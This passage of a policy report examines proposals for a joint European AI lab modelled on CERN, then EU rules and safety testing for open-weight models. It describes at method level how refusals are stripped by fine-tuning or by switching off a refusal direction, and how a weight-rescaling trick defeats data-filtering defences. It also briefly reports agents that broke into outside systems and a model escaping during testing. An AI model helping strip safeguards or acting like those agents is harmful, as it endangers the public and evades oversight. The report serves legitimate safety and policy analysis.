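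In 2023, Google DeepMind published a way round this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If they exchange data every 500 steps, the connection in this example holds up the work for 16 seconds out of about 5,000. DiLoCo matched ordinary training in DeepMind's experiments, but the models had at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a 10-billion-parameter model across several continents. A lab spread over seven countries would have good reason to develop the method further, but relying on it for its flagship model would be risky.

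Using one machine would be simpler but politically harder. JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, so it could supply the full 100 million hours in just under six months if it had no other users. The allocation would take about 30% of the capacity of all EuroHPC's current machines, compared with EUROPA's 2.5%. The members can also offer national machines, and LUMI-AI should add a lot of capacity in late 2027. If EFAI receives its full allocation before then, other scientists will have noticeably less computing time.

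### What the money buys

The private pledges work out at €160 million a year. If EFAI spent half of that on researchers and engineers at a full cost of €400,000 each, it could employ 200. That is enough for a serious research lab, smaller than Mistral's science team but far larger than a SPRIND team. Because EFAI would have no product or customers to support, nearly all 200 could do research.

AMI raised more money in a single round than EFAI's partners have pledged over five years. AMI can also offer shares, which EFAI cannot do as a non-profit. EFAI would have to attract people by offering computing time, freedom to publish and secure jobs in Europe. That offer could appeal to a university researcher who has trouble getting chips, but less to someone with an offer from Google DeepMind. The OECD post's figure of 87 out of 100 top researchers does not show how many would accept such a job.

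A lab's legal form also affects pay. CERN is an international organisation established by treaty, and its staff pay an internal tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. A treaty body for AI could use the same tax advantage to compete for staff, but parliaments would have to ratify the treaty. Founders can set up a non-profit under one country's law within months, but its employees normally pay ordinary taxes, and disputes among the governments go through that country's courts.

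### How CERN works

Twelve European countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it came into force 14 months later. The organisation now has 25 member states. Each sends two delegates to the CERN Council, usually one from government and one scientist, but has a single vote. Many decisions need only a simple majority, others need two-thirds of the members, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. The Council appoints a director-general, who runs the laboratory, so member states don't have to agree on each experiment.

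CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, averaged over recent years. The budget is well over a billion Swiss francs a year, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. Associate members pay less and have fewer rights. The convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

The next table estimates what each of EFAI's founders would pay for a large joint lab under CERN's rules. It divides an assumed cost of €10 billion a year among them in proportion to the approximate size of their economies.

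| Country | Share of the seven countries' output | Contribution per year | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37% | €3.7 billion | 14% |
| France | 24% | €2.4 billion | 14% |
| Italy | 19% | €1.9 billion | 14% |
| Netherlands | 10% | €1.0 billion | 14% |
| Poland | 7% | €0.7 billion | 14% |
| Finland | 2% | €0.2 billion | 14% |
| Luxembourg | 1% | €0.1 billion | 14% |

Germany and France would pay 61% of the cost and have two of the seven votes. They accept a similar arrangement at CERN, where the sums are smaller and nobody expects to sell the results. For an AI lab, they might insist on votes in proportion to their contributions. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, used this system, and the United States at first held about 61% of it. Proportional voting keeps the largest contributors interested but gives them effective control of the project,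 so smaller countries might prefer to buy access from a company.

CERN also relies on people it does not employ for much of its work. It has fewer than 3,000 staff, while more than 12,000 visiting scientists use its machines, most of them employed by their home universities. A joint AI lab could use visitors to spread knowledge across its member states. But someone has to keep a training run going for months, which is difficult for visitors who have to return home to teach.

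CERN's equipment stays useful much longer than computers do. Its Proton Synchrotron, an accelerator that started running in 1959, still supplies particles to the Large Hadron Collider. The Collider took 14 years from approval to its first beam and had no competitor when it opened. An AI cluster loses most of its advantage within a few years, so any lab that took 14 years to build one would have wasted its money.

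### What people have meant by "CERN for AI"

People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want different things. In a 2017 article in *The New York Times*, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an international research effort on problems that companies were neglecting, such as teaching machines to read well enough to help medicine. Its results would be a public good. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories founded in 2018, wanted a central research facility where scientists from different countries could meet and work.

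After ChatGPT appeared, the emphasis moved to computing. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that builds open datasets, asked governments for a public supercomputer with about 100,000 chips, on which researchers would train more powerful open models. In the same year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed almost the opposite in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their highly secure lab would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else.

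European officials have used the CERN comparison for other projects too. The Commission had promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, according to Science|Business. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the partnership behind the AI gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI", EUbusiness reported. The gigafactories will rent out chips and have no joint research programme, so they resemble CERN only in that several governments are paying for expensive machines. The European Commission (2025) said the same month that it would also set up the research council to pool resources.

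Later that year the Commission launched RAISE, an institute for the use of AI in science. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* gives its budget as €107 million and describes it as a distributed network. RAISE has no central laboratory and cannot afford one. EFAI resembles CERN more than the gigafactories or RAISE do, because its research is open, several governments are members and its computers are pooled. But its yearly budget, excluding computing time, is about a sixth of CERN's.

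### The larger designs

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* is among the most detailed plans for a European lab. The lab would bring together leading researchers and give them excellent resources and freedom over their research to develop AI that people can trust. CFG links the idea to a report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who found that Europe suffers from fragmented markets, scattered investment and too little venture capital. On this view, one large public project could succeed where many small grants have failed.

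CFG estimated that the lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, mostly for computing. That is at least €10 billion a year, about 50 times EFAI's annual funding. If two-thirds of the three-year total went on clusters at the price Woodward and Rogoyski give, it would buy between 460,000 and 900,000 chips, in the range of Colossus 2. These chips would need more than half a gigawatt of power, and possibly more than 1.5 gigawatts. Finding sites with that much electricity could take most of the three years.

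The plan also has tiers of membership, so that trusted countries outside the EU could take part without the full rights of core members. This would be useful because Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, have many of Europe's best AI researchers. But including outside countries also makes security harder, because a partner that contributes researchers will want them to see the most important work, while core members may want to keep that work to themselves. CFG therefore combines the tiers with strict protection for the most sensitive research. Such a lab could publish much of its science, but it would be less open than CERN or the Apertus project.

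*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published with outside experts in late 2025, proposes that "bridge powers", its term for middle powers, in and beyond Europe combine their computing, talent and data to develop advanced AI. A group that included Canada, Japan and South Korea as well as European countries would have more chips and researchers than EFAI. But it would have to train models in data centres separated by oceans or persuade most of its members to pay for computers in another country.

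Such a group would have to choose among three starting points. Continuing to train an existing open model is the cheapest option, but a lab learns less from it than from training a model from scratch. Training a large conventional model would give the members know-how and a product they control, but with EFAI's computing power the result would be something like Mistral Large 4, which Europe already has. Searching for a better architecture is the only option that might produce a large advance on a small budget, but it is also the most likely to produce nothing usable.

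The staff a lab needs depends on whether it builds a conventional model or develops new architectures. A conventional model requires experienced engineers, most of whom work for companies. New architectures require people with unusual ideas, many of whom work at universities and could keep their posts while working for the lab part-time. EFAI's stated aims suit this second group, which it can hire more easily.

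### Would the lab arrive too late?

Critics of a joint lab say it would spend its first years reproducing what companies had already done. EFAI will start in 2027 with at most about 11,400 chips, when the leading companies have several hundred thousand each, and it will have no models, software or customers of its own. Mistral released its first model five months after its founding, while EFAI took more than twice as long to get from announcement to launch.

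EFAI's supporters can reply with SPRIND's argument that a newcomer's best chance lies in new technology. The argument has some force, since the Google team that designed the transformer in 2017 was small and used only eight chips for its main experiments. But thousands of engineers at other companies have since spent years improving transformers, so a new design that is better in principle could still lose a comparison in 2028. EFAI could show that its design improves faster with size, but it would then need far more computing power to prove this at the scale that matters.

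Even if EFAI develops a better architecture, American and Chinese companies can start using it the week it is published, with many times as many chips. CERN's staff invented the World Wide Web, and CERN gave it to the public in 1993. Everyone benefited, but most of the large companies built on it are American. That would be a good outcome for a lab whose purpose was scientific progress, but seven governments are funding EFAI to make Europe less dependent, and some of them will probably ask it to delay publication.

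### Can several governments run a lab?

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the usual cautionary example for joint projects. When its seven members signed the agreement in 2006, they planned to start the machine in 2016, but they now expect research to begin in 2034. Members supply most of the parts instead of paying cash so that their own industries gain experience. As a result, parts from many suppliers have to fit together exactly, and the central team cannot simply replace a supplier that falls behind.

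EFAI's public contribution also comes largely in kind, as time on national machines. GPU-hours are much easier to combine than reactor parts, and a lab can move a small experiment from Finland to Italy in a day. But as with reactor parts, the national contributors have the final say. A supercomputing centre that answers to its own ministry may put a national emergency or a local university ahead of EFAI, and the lab could do little about it.

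At CERN, governments avoid much of this by leaving daily decisions to a director and paying in cash. The CERN Council approves budgets and large machines years ahead, and physicists decide the rest. An AI lab needs to make some large decisions much faster, such as whether to stop a training run that costs €20 million or buy a new generation of chips. Seven governments could give the director a yearly budget and agree not to intervene, but finance ministries seldom give up control of sums this large. Money from EFAI's private partners may help, because the lab could use it to rent chips when a public centre refuses.

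Another way to avoid the problem would be for one country to fund the lab alone. *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (Gressani, 2026), written for the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, presents calculations from a plan called Prométhée, according to which France could still do this. One government can choose a site, a director and a supplier without consulting six others, but it would also carry the whole cost, and a French election could end the project. By contrast, CERN, which several countries fund, survived Spain's departure in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983.

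### Would it speed up the race?

People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI are divided over joint labs. Some fear that another state-backed developer will push the others to move faster and make it harder to agree on limits. Governments that have spent billions on a lab may also be less willing to regulate it.

EFAI is too small for the first effect to be large, because no leading company is likely to change its plans in response to a lab with a few per cent of its computing power. CFG's version could have a large effect, since it would have as many chips as some of today's leaders. Its advocates reply that the race is already under way and that a public lab could spend a larger share of its effort on reliability than a company can. That depends on the lab keeping to its mission when it falls behind, and OpenAI's history as a non-profit gives little reason to expect that it would.

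MAGIC would avoid the problem in theory by closing all other frontier labs. This would slow the race if the United States and China agreed, but no European government can make them agree. Without such an agreement, a joint lab is one more competitor, so arguments for MAGIC do not apply to EFAI.

An open lab that publishes a much more efficient way to train models lowers the cost of developing dangerous abilities for everyone, including those with no interest in safety. EFAI could withhold such a result, but it would have to define this exception to its openness before it made the discovery.

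### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Some researchers think that governments should copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rather than CERN. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI inspectorate would check large data centres and test advanced models. It would need fewer chips than a frontier lab, and it would deal with risks from models built outside a joint lab, including unsafe American and Chinese models that a European lab would not make safer.

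Belfield's 2024 paper proposed both an IAEA for AI and a jointly owned lab, and Europe already has a precedent for combining inspection with research. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Commission employs nuclear inspectors and runs a research centre that develops measurement methods for them. A jointly owned AI lab could likewise train people to judge whether a company's account of its model is plausible, which would be difficult for inspectors who have never trained a large model.

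Combining the two roles creates a conflict of interest, since companies will not want to show their methods to a competitor's staff. The Commission already faces a mild form of this conflict because it supports EFAI and also enforces the EU's rules on systemic-risk models. A single training run using about 7% of EFAI's yearly computing would cross the rules' 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the Commission could end up supervising a lab it helped to found, and companies would complain if it were lenient.

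The objection is strongest when money and experts are scarce. If Europe can hire only 200 people who understand frontier models, it has to decide whether they should build models or inspect them. For €160 million a year, governments could fund an inspectorate larger than most of the world's AI security institutes. But EFAI's private partners pledged their money for research, and few would give it to a regulator.

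### What a serious attempt would take

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, argues that a serious attempt to build frontier AI would take far more money and political commitment than most sovereign AI projects have received. In his view, half-measures are a poor bargain because a country pays for a lab and still depends on foreign models for its most important work.

By a rough estimate, a lab with a cluster less than a fifth of the size of Colossus 2 would need more than $2 billion a year, roughly nine times EFAI's funding. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price, a cluster of 100,000 chips that stayed competitive for four years would cost around $1 billion a year. A thousand researchers and engineers at an average of $1 million would cost another $1 billion, and electricity would add perhaps $150 million.

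The seven countries could afford it, since together they produce about €12 trillion a year and even CFG's €10 billion would be less than 0.1% of that. They would find it harder to agree on one site, give one director control of the money and keep paying after several years without a model that beats the leaders. A company that fell behind for that long would lose its investors, but political loyalty can keep a public lab open. This can help basic research, but it can also keep money going to a project that has failed.

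Advocates of half-measures can reasonably argue that EFAI is useful even if it does not provide independence by itself. It can train a few hundred people, test ideas that companies ignore, and give governments a team they could expand if foreign models became unavailable. This is the insurance argument for a national lab, except that seven countries share the cost. The argument holds only if the lab trains some fairly large models, because people who run only small experiments will not learn to manage a cluster of 100,000 chips.

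Expansion would need public money soon. In October 2026, 59 European scientists, entrepreneurs and business leaders published The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter to the EU's leaders. Its five priorities include flagship institutions for European talent. The letter says that governments are now negotiating the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, and warns that whatever they leave out will not exist before 2035. If EFAI's five years of private money start in 2027, they will end in about 2032, partway through that budget period.

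## Safety testing when the weights are published

Most of the labs described so far publish at least some of their models' weights. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use a model, cut off anyone who abuses it and repair faults after release, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5 in June 2026. A lab that publishes a model's weights can remove them from its website, but it has no control over copies already downloaded.

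Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals by training it on a few examples of complying. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, using the company's own service for customising models. A year later, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one direction in the models' internal signals, and that they could switch refusal off without any training.

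A lab that tests only the version it plans to publish learns how the model will behave for ordinary users, but it has to attack the model to find out what an attacker could do with it. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already considered below its danger threshold, so the company went ahead with the release. This kind of test takes specialists and chips, and the lab has to decide in advance which result would stop the release.

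### What EU law requires of open developers

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation requirement but not the other two.

To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and pass on the model. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 rule out licences that require separate permission for some commercial uses. Mistral's licence for Large 4 requires companies to get such permission before offering the model as a service, so Large 4 probably does not qualify. Cohere's Command models don't qualify because businesses must pay to use them. Apertus and K2 Horizon probably qualify because they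 use the Apache 2.0 licence.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must run tests, including adversarial ones, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law applies these duties to open models too because, according to its preamble, the required measures may be harder to take after an open release.

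Among the labs in the earlier sections, Mistral is the most likely to have these duties already. The estimate for Large 4 is about twice the threshold, but it is too rough to confirm this. The larger Apertus model and the K2 Horizon flagship are below the threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

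The rules are much weaker for people who later modify a model. Under the same guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than 1% of the original compute, so the EU relies almost entirely on the original developer to foresee what others will do.

### The Code of Practice

Most developers that want to show they comply follow a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

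A developer that follows the safety chapter first writes a safety framework. It then examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk it must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, according to extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The developer tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model.

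The chapter in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows simpler methods only where they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. Otherwise, signatories will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, though the requirement takes into account how the developer distributes the model.

That last requirement is the hardest for an open developer to meet, because no known safeguard survives determined fine-tuning. Read strictly, it allows a developer to publish the weights only if the model would be acceptably safe without any safeguards. This is sensible, but it would prevent more and more open releases as models improve.

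The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Domyn among the signatories, but not G42, Naver, LG or the Swiss universities. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers without a systemic-risk model may sign that chapter voluntarily, so a signature doesn't show that a company has such a model. Domyn's signature may have little effect on its testing, because its planned EUROPA model will probably stay below the systemic-risk threshold.

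### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission says it will normally begin with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail.

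The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, so it can be proportionally larger for small companies. Mistral's reported revenue for 2025 was $200 million, or about €170 million. Three per cent of that is about €5 million, so a fine based on that year could reach €15 million, or about 9% of revenue.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly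 in connection with specific incidents.

The cases made public so far concern American companies. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

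A recall would be much less effective for an open-weight model. The Commission could make Mistral remove Large 4 from its own site and from Hugging Face, but people who had downloaded it would still have it. The power to ask questions and run tests before release is therefore more useful for such models than being able to withdraw them.

That kind of supervision needs staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups also complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much compute a developer used. For example, outsiders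 can only estimate whether Large 4 is above the threshold.

### What the labs promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish safety frameworks. Each organisation would explain which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it would not tolerate, and what it would do at that level, including not releasing the model. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the 16, six of which are from outside the United States and China: Cohere, G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung and Abu Dhabi's TII.

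The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, ten of the 16 had done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Cohere, G42 and Naver. Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices, and Mistral and TII had published none.

LG did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and METR lists no safety framework from the company. LG reviews its AI projects for ethical risks and reports on this each year, but these reviews don't commit it to withholding a dangerous model.

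| Lab | Risks covered | Thresholds | Who tests | What it publishes | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No public framework by December 2025 | None public | Not public | Weights and benchmark scores, but not training data | No public rule |
| Cohere | Malware, child abuse material, discrimination, insecure code | None | Own staff, customers and outside security testers | Framework | No stated condition |
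| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | For both risks | Own staff, with yearly outside reviews | Framework; promises a transparency report | Safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as for biochemical weapons | No capability thresholds | Own staff, every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance | Framework | High risk without further safeguards |
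| LG | Ethical risks of each project | None public for catastrophic risks | Own staff | Yearly ethics report | No public rule |

Cohere (2025) judges risk by the setting in which businesses use its models. It considers it unlikely that someone will use a model to write malware, because companies control what their staff do with their systems. Before significant releases, an outside firm also tries to break into the software. The low risk rating is reasonable for a bank's internal assistant, and Cohere acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would carry different risks. But Cohere also publishes weights, and no employer supervises someone who downloads them at home, so the main reason for the low rating no longer applies.

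G42's framework has four levels of security and mentions open-source release only at the lowest, for models that pose no significant security risk. But the UAE's best-known open models come from TII, which has no framework on METR's list, and from the university's Institute of Foundation Models, which is not part of G42. The institute's own tests of K2 Horizon did not cover chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

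South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties only on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A team in the state's contest could reach about a seventh of that in six months with its allotted chips, so the contest's models will probably stay outside those rules.

### Independent ratings

The few independent ratings of AI companies' safety frameworks give low scores. SaferAI, a French non-profit, marked 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a median score of 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Cohere's score was low partly because SaferAI looked for plans against catastrophic risks, and Cohere had written about everyday ones.

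SaferAI's founder says in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so it is not a neutral judge of G42.

Mistral had no framework for SaferAI to rate, but it came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It scored 0.33 against Anthropic's 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its index relies on what companies publish or choose to submit, so Mistral may test more than its score suggests, although a company that had thoroughly attacked its own model before publishing it would have good reason to say so.

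A company can also weaken or abandon its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at certain danger levels. An open-weight lab that dropped such a promise could not correct the mistake after publishing the weights.

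### What government testers can offer

A lab with a few hundred employees is unlikely to have its own specialists in viruses, nuclear weapons and network attacks. An AI security institute can employ such specialists and lend them to many labs. It may also have classified information about what attackers are trying to do, which a company could not easily get.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the most to offer. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, and it has tested leading American models before release. Small labs can also use Inspect, its free software for running tests, without permission. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research centre, with plans for about 30 staff. Canada's opened the same month with C$50 million over five years, much of it for research grants. Canada has awarded Cohere nearly five times that amount for computing.

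On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to set up an AI safety and security institute. It began as a small team drawing on the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, explain that it will advise the government and evaluate models but will not regulate companies. Labs may therefore be more willing to show it an unreleased model. Its scope, budget rules and permanent location are still undecided. The article suggests a state-owned limited company as one possible form, partly because an institute paying ordinary civil-service salaries would struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want.

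No institute has announced testing any of these labs' models before release. The closest case is a joint exercise, published in 2025, in which several institutes tested Mistral Large and a Google model in ten languages, but both models were already public. Institutes may have run private tests, since they don't always publish their work. South Korea's contest included some safety questions, but another public agency set them, and they counted towards a team's total score, so a team could make up for weak safety results with good mathematics results.

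Institutes can test a published model without the developer's permission, as the American one did with DeepSeek's. This helps governments prepare, but it comes too late to influence the release. In October 2026, 23 days passed between Mistral's preview of Large 4 and the publication of its weights, which left time for earlier testing. Mistral used those days to improve the model's programming ability, and a government team could have used them to test whether it could be turned into a weapon.

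### Taking dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker gains much less by removing its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. The team came from the University of Oxford, Britain's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models.

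The researchers had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The rest, more than 91%, went straight into the training data.

The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters.

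To measure what the models knew, the team used multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that someone working on a biological weapon would also need. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects.

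The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes dangerous material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it but did not change the filtered models' scores.

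Each attack of ten thousand steps took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which costs about $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get, because the documents and test questions they used took experts and more than $200,000 to build.

### Where filtering fails

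A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models performed well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes tamper-resistant protection against such attacks as an unaddressed problem. The problem matters more now that agents routinely search the web. However, somebody who can find the right paper already has much of what they need, so the model's help may add less.

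Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents but can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

A more basic criticism came in October 2026. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that slow relearning does not show that a model is hard to tamper with. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds. A toy model shows why:

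answer = u × v × input

The model gives the same answers with u = 10 and v = 0.1 as with u = 1 and v = 1. But a small training step changes the answer in proportion to u² + v², which is about 100 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the first version learns about 50 times as fast. An attacker can switch between the two versions by rescaling the weights. The paper reports that rescaling an unfiltered model in this way, with little compute, reproduced the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues had found.

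If this holds for larger models, the 10,000-step figure applies to only one attack, and a cleverer one could need far fewer steps. The filtered models would still lack the knowledge when first downloaded, which gives some protection against people who can run a model but not retrain it.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with extra training steps that raise the model's error on medical text, inserted between ordinary steps on the filtered text. Jaggi is one of the leaders of Apertus. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to make the resulting model match an unfiltered one as after filtering alone. The October criticism may apply here too, because the extra steps could make the model slow to learn from further training without making the knowledge harder to recover by other means.

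Evidence on data filtering from models of DNA and proteins is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data weakened models on tasks involving viruses, and that restoring this ability took more resources in larger models. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could still predict how dangerous a virus was from the internal signals of Evo 2, a model whose developers had left out some viral data, without further training of the model. A lab should therefore test what its filtered model can still do rather than assume that the filter worked.

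### Could these labs use it?

The cost of filtering training data would not stop these labs. The filtering for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. At the same rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 80,000 GPU-hours, a little over 1% of the computing in the larger Apertus model's main training run. At $2 an hour, that would cost $160,000.

Languages are a bigger problem for Apertus, whose training text covers 1,811 of them. A list of mostly English scientific terms would miss a paper in Korean or Russian, and a model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another. EUROPA needs to cover only 24 languages, so its developers could more realistically have experts check the list in each one.

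Filtering is also a poor fit for cybersecurity, because a model learns to find software flaws largely from the same material that teaches it to program. Mistral sells Large 4 partly for security work, so it is unlikely to remove knowledge that its customers are paying for. Training from scratch has a safety advantage because the lab controls the training data. A lab that starts from somebody else's weights, as Sarvam did with its first model after its selection, has to accept whatever capabilities that model already has.

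Researchers would need larger models to settle how well filtering works. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years to British safety research, including work on the security of open models. Nobody has signed a contract yet, according to Dina (2026), *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*. If Nvidia delivers the computing time, $50 million a year would cover two or three training runs the size of the larger Apertus model, enough to compare a filtered version with an unfiltered one.

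### Does openness make models safer?

Supporters of open release say that outsiders find problems that developers miss or prefer not to mention. In the South Korean contest, for example, critics discovered that part of Naver's model came from Alibaba because they could compare the weights. Safety research also depends on openness. O'Brien and colleagues could measure the effect of a filter only because they knew exactly what was in their training data, and they published their models so that others could repeat the work. Publishing models makes corrections possible, such as the October criticism of their findings.

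Opponents reply that an outsider who finds a dangerous flaw in a published model cannot get it fixed in every copy. A closed lab would repair its model after such a report, but when the weights are public, the report may only help attackers find the flaw.

An auditor checking whether a lab removed dangerous material needs the training data, the filter and the logs, while an attacker needs only the weights. Mistral publishes its weights but keeps its training data secret, which helps attackers more than auditors. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scores it zero on disclosing how it acquires its data. It would often be safer for a lab to publish its data, methods and test results but keep the weights of a risky model private. Even then, the lab would have to withhold some material. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they had filtered out, because a collection of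 them would help an attacker undo the filter.

Labs that trail the leaders can also defend publishing their weights by pointing out that more capable open models already exist. Large 4 scores below the best Chinese open models on general ability and on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, so it offers a criminal little that DeepSeek has not already published. This is a fair argument for Large 4 today, but it would fail if Beijing stopped its companies from releasing their models. A European open model could then be the most capable one available to download. Governments want their own labs in case that happens, but that is also when an open release would add the most risk.

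### Releasing in stages

A lab can widen access to a model in stages. It can begin with its own staff and outside testers, then offer the model as an online service that it can switch off, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published four versions of increasing size over nine months. Mistral's preview of Large 4 could serve the same purpose if the company gave testers enough time and was prepared to cancel the release.

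A lab can also give weights only to selected users, as Mistral does with the less restricted version of Large 4 that it offers to vetted partners. This protects the model only while every partner keeps its copy safe. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

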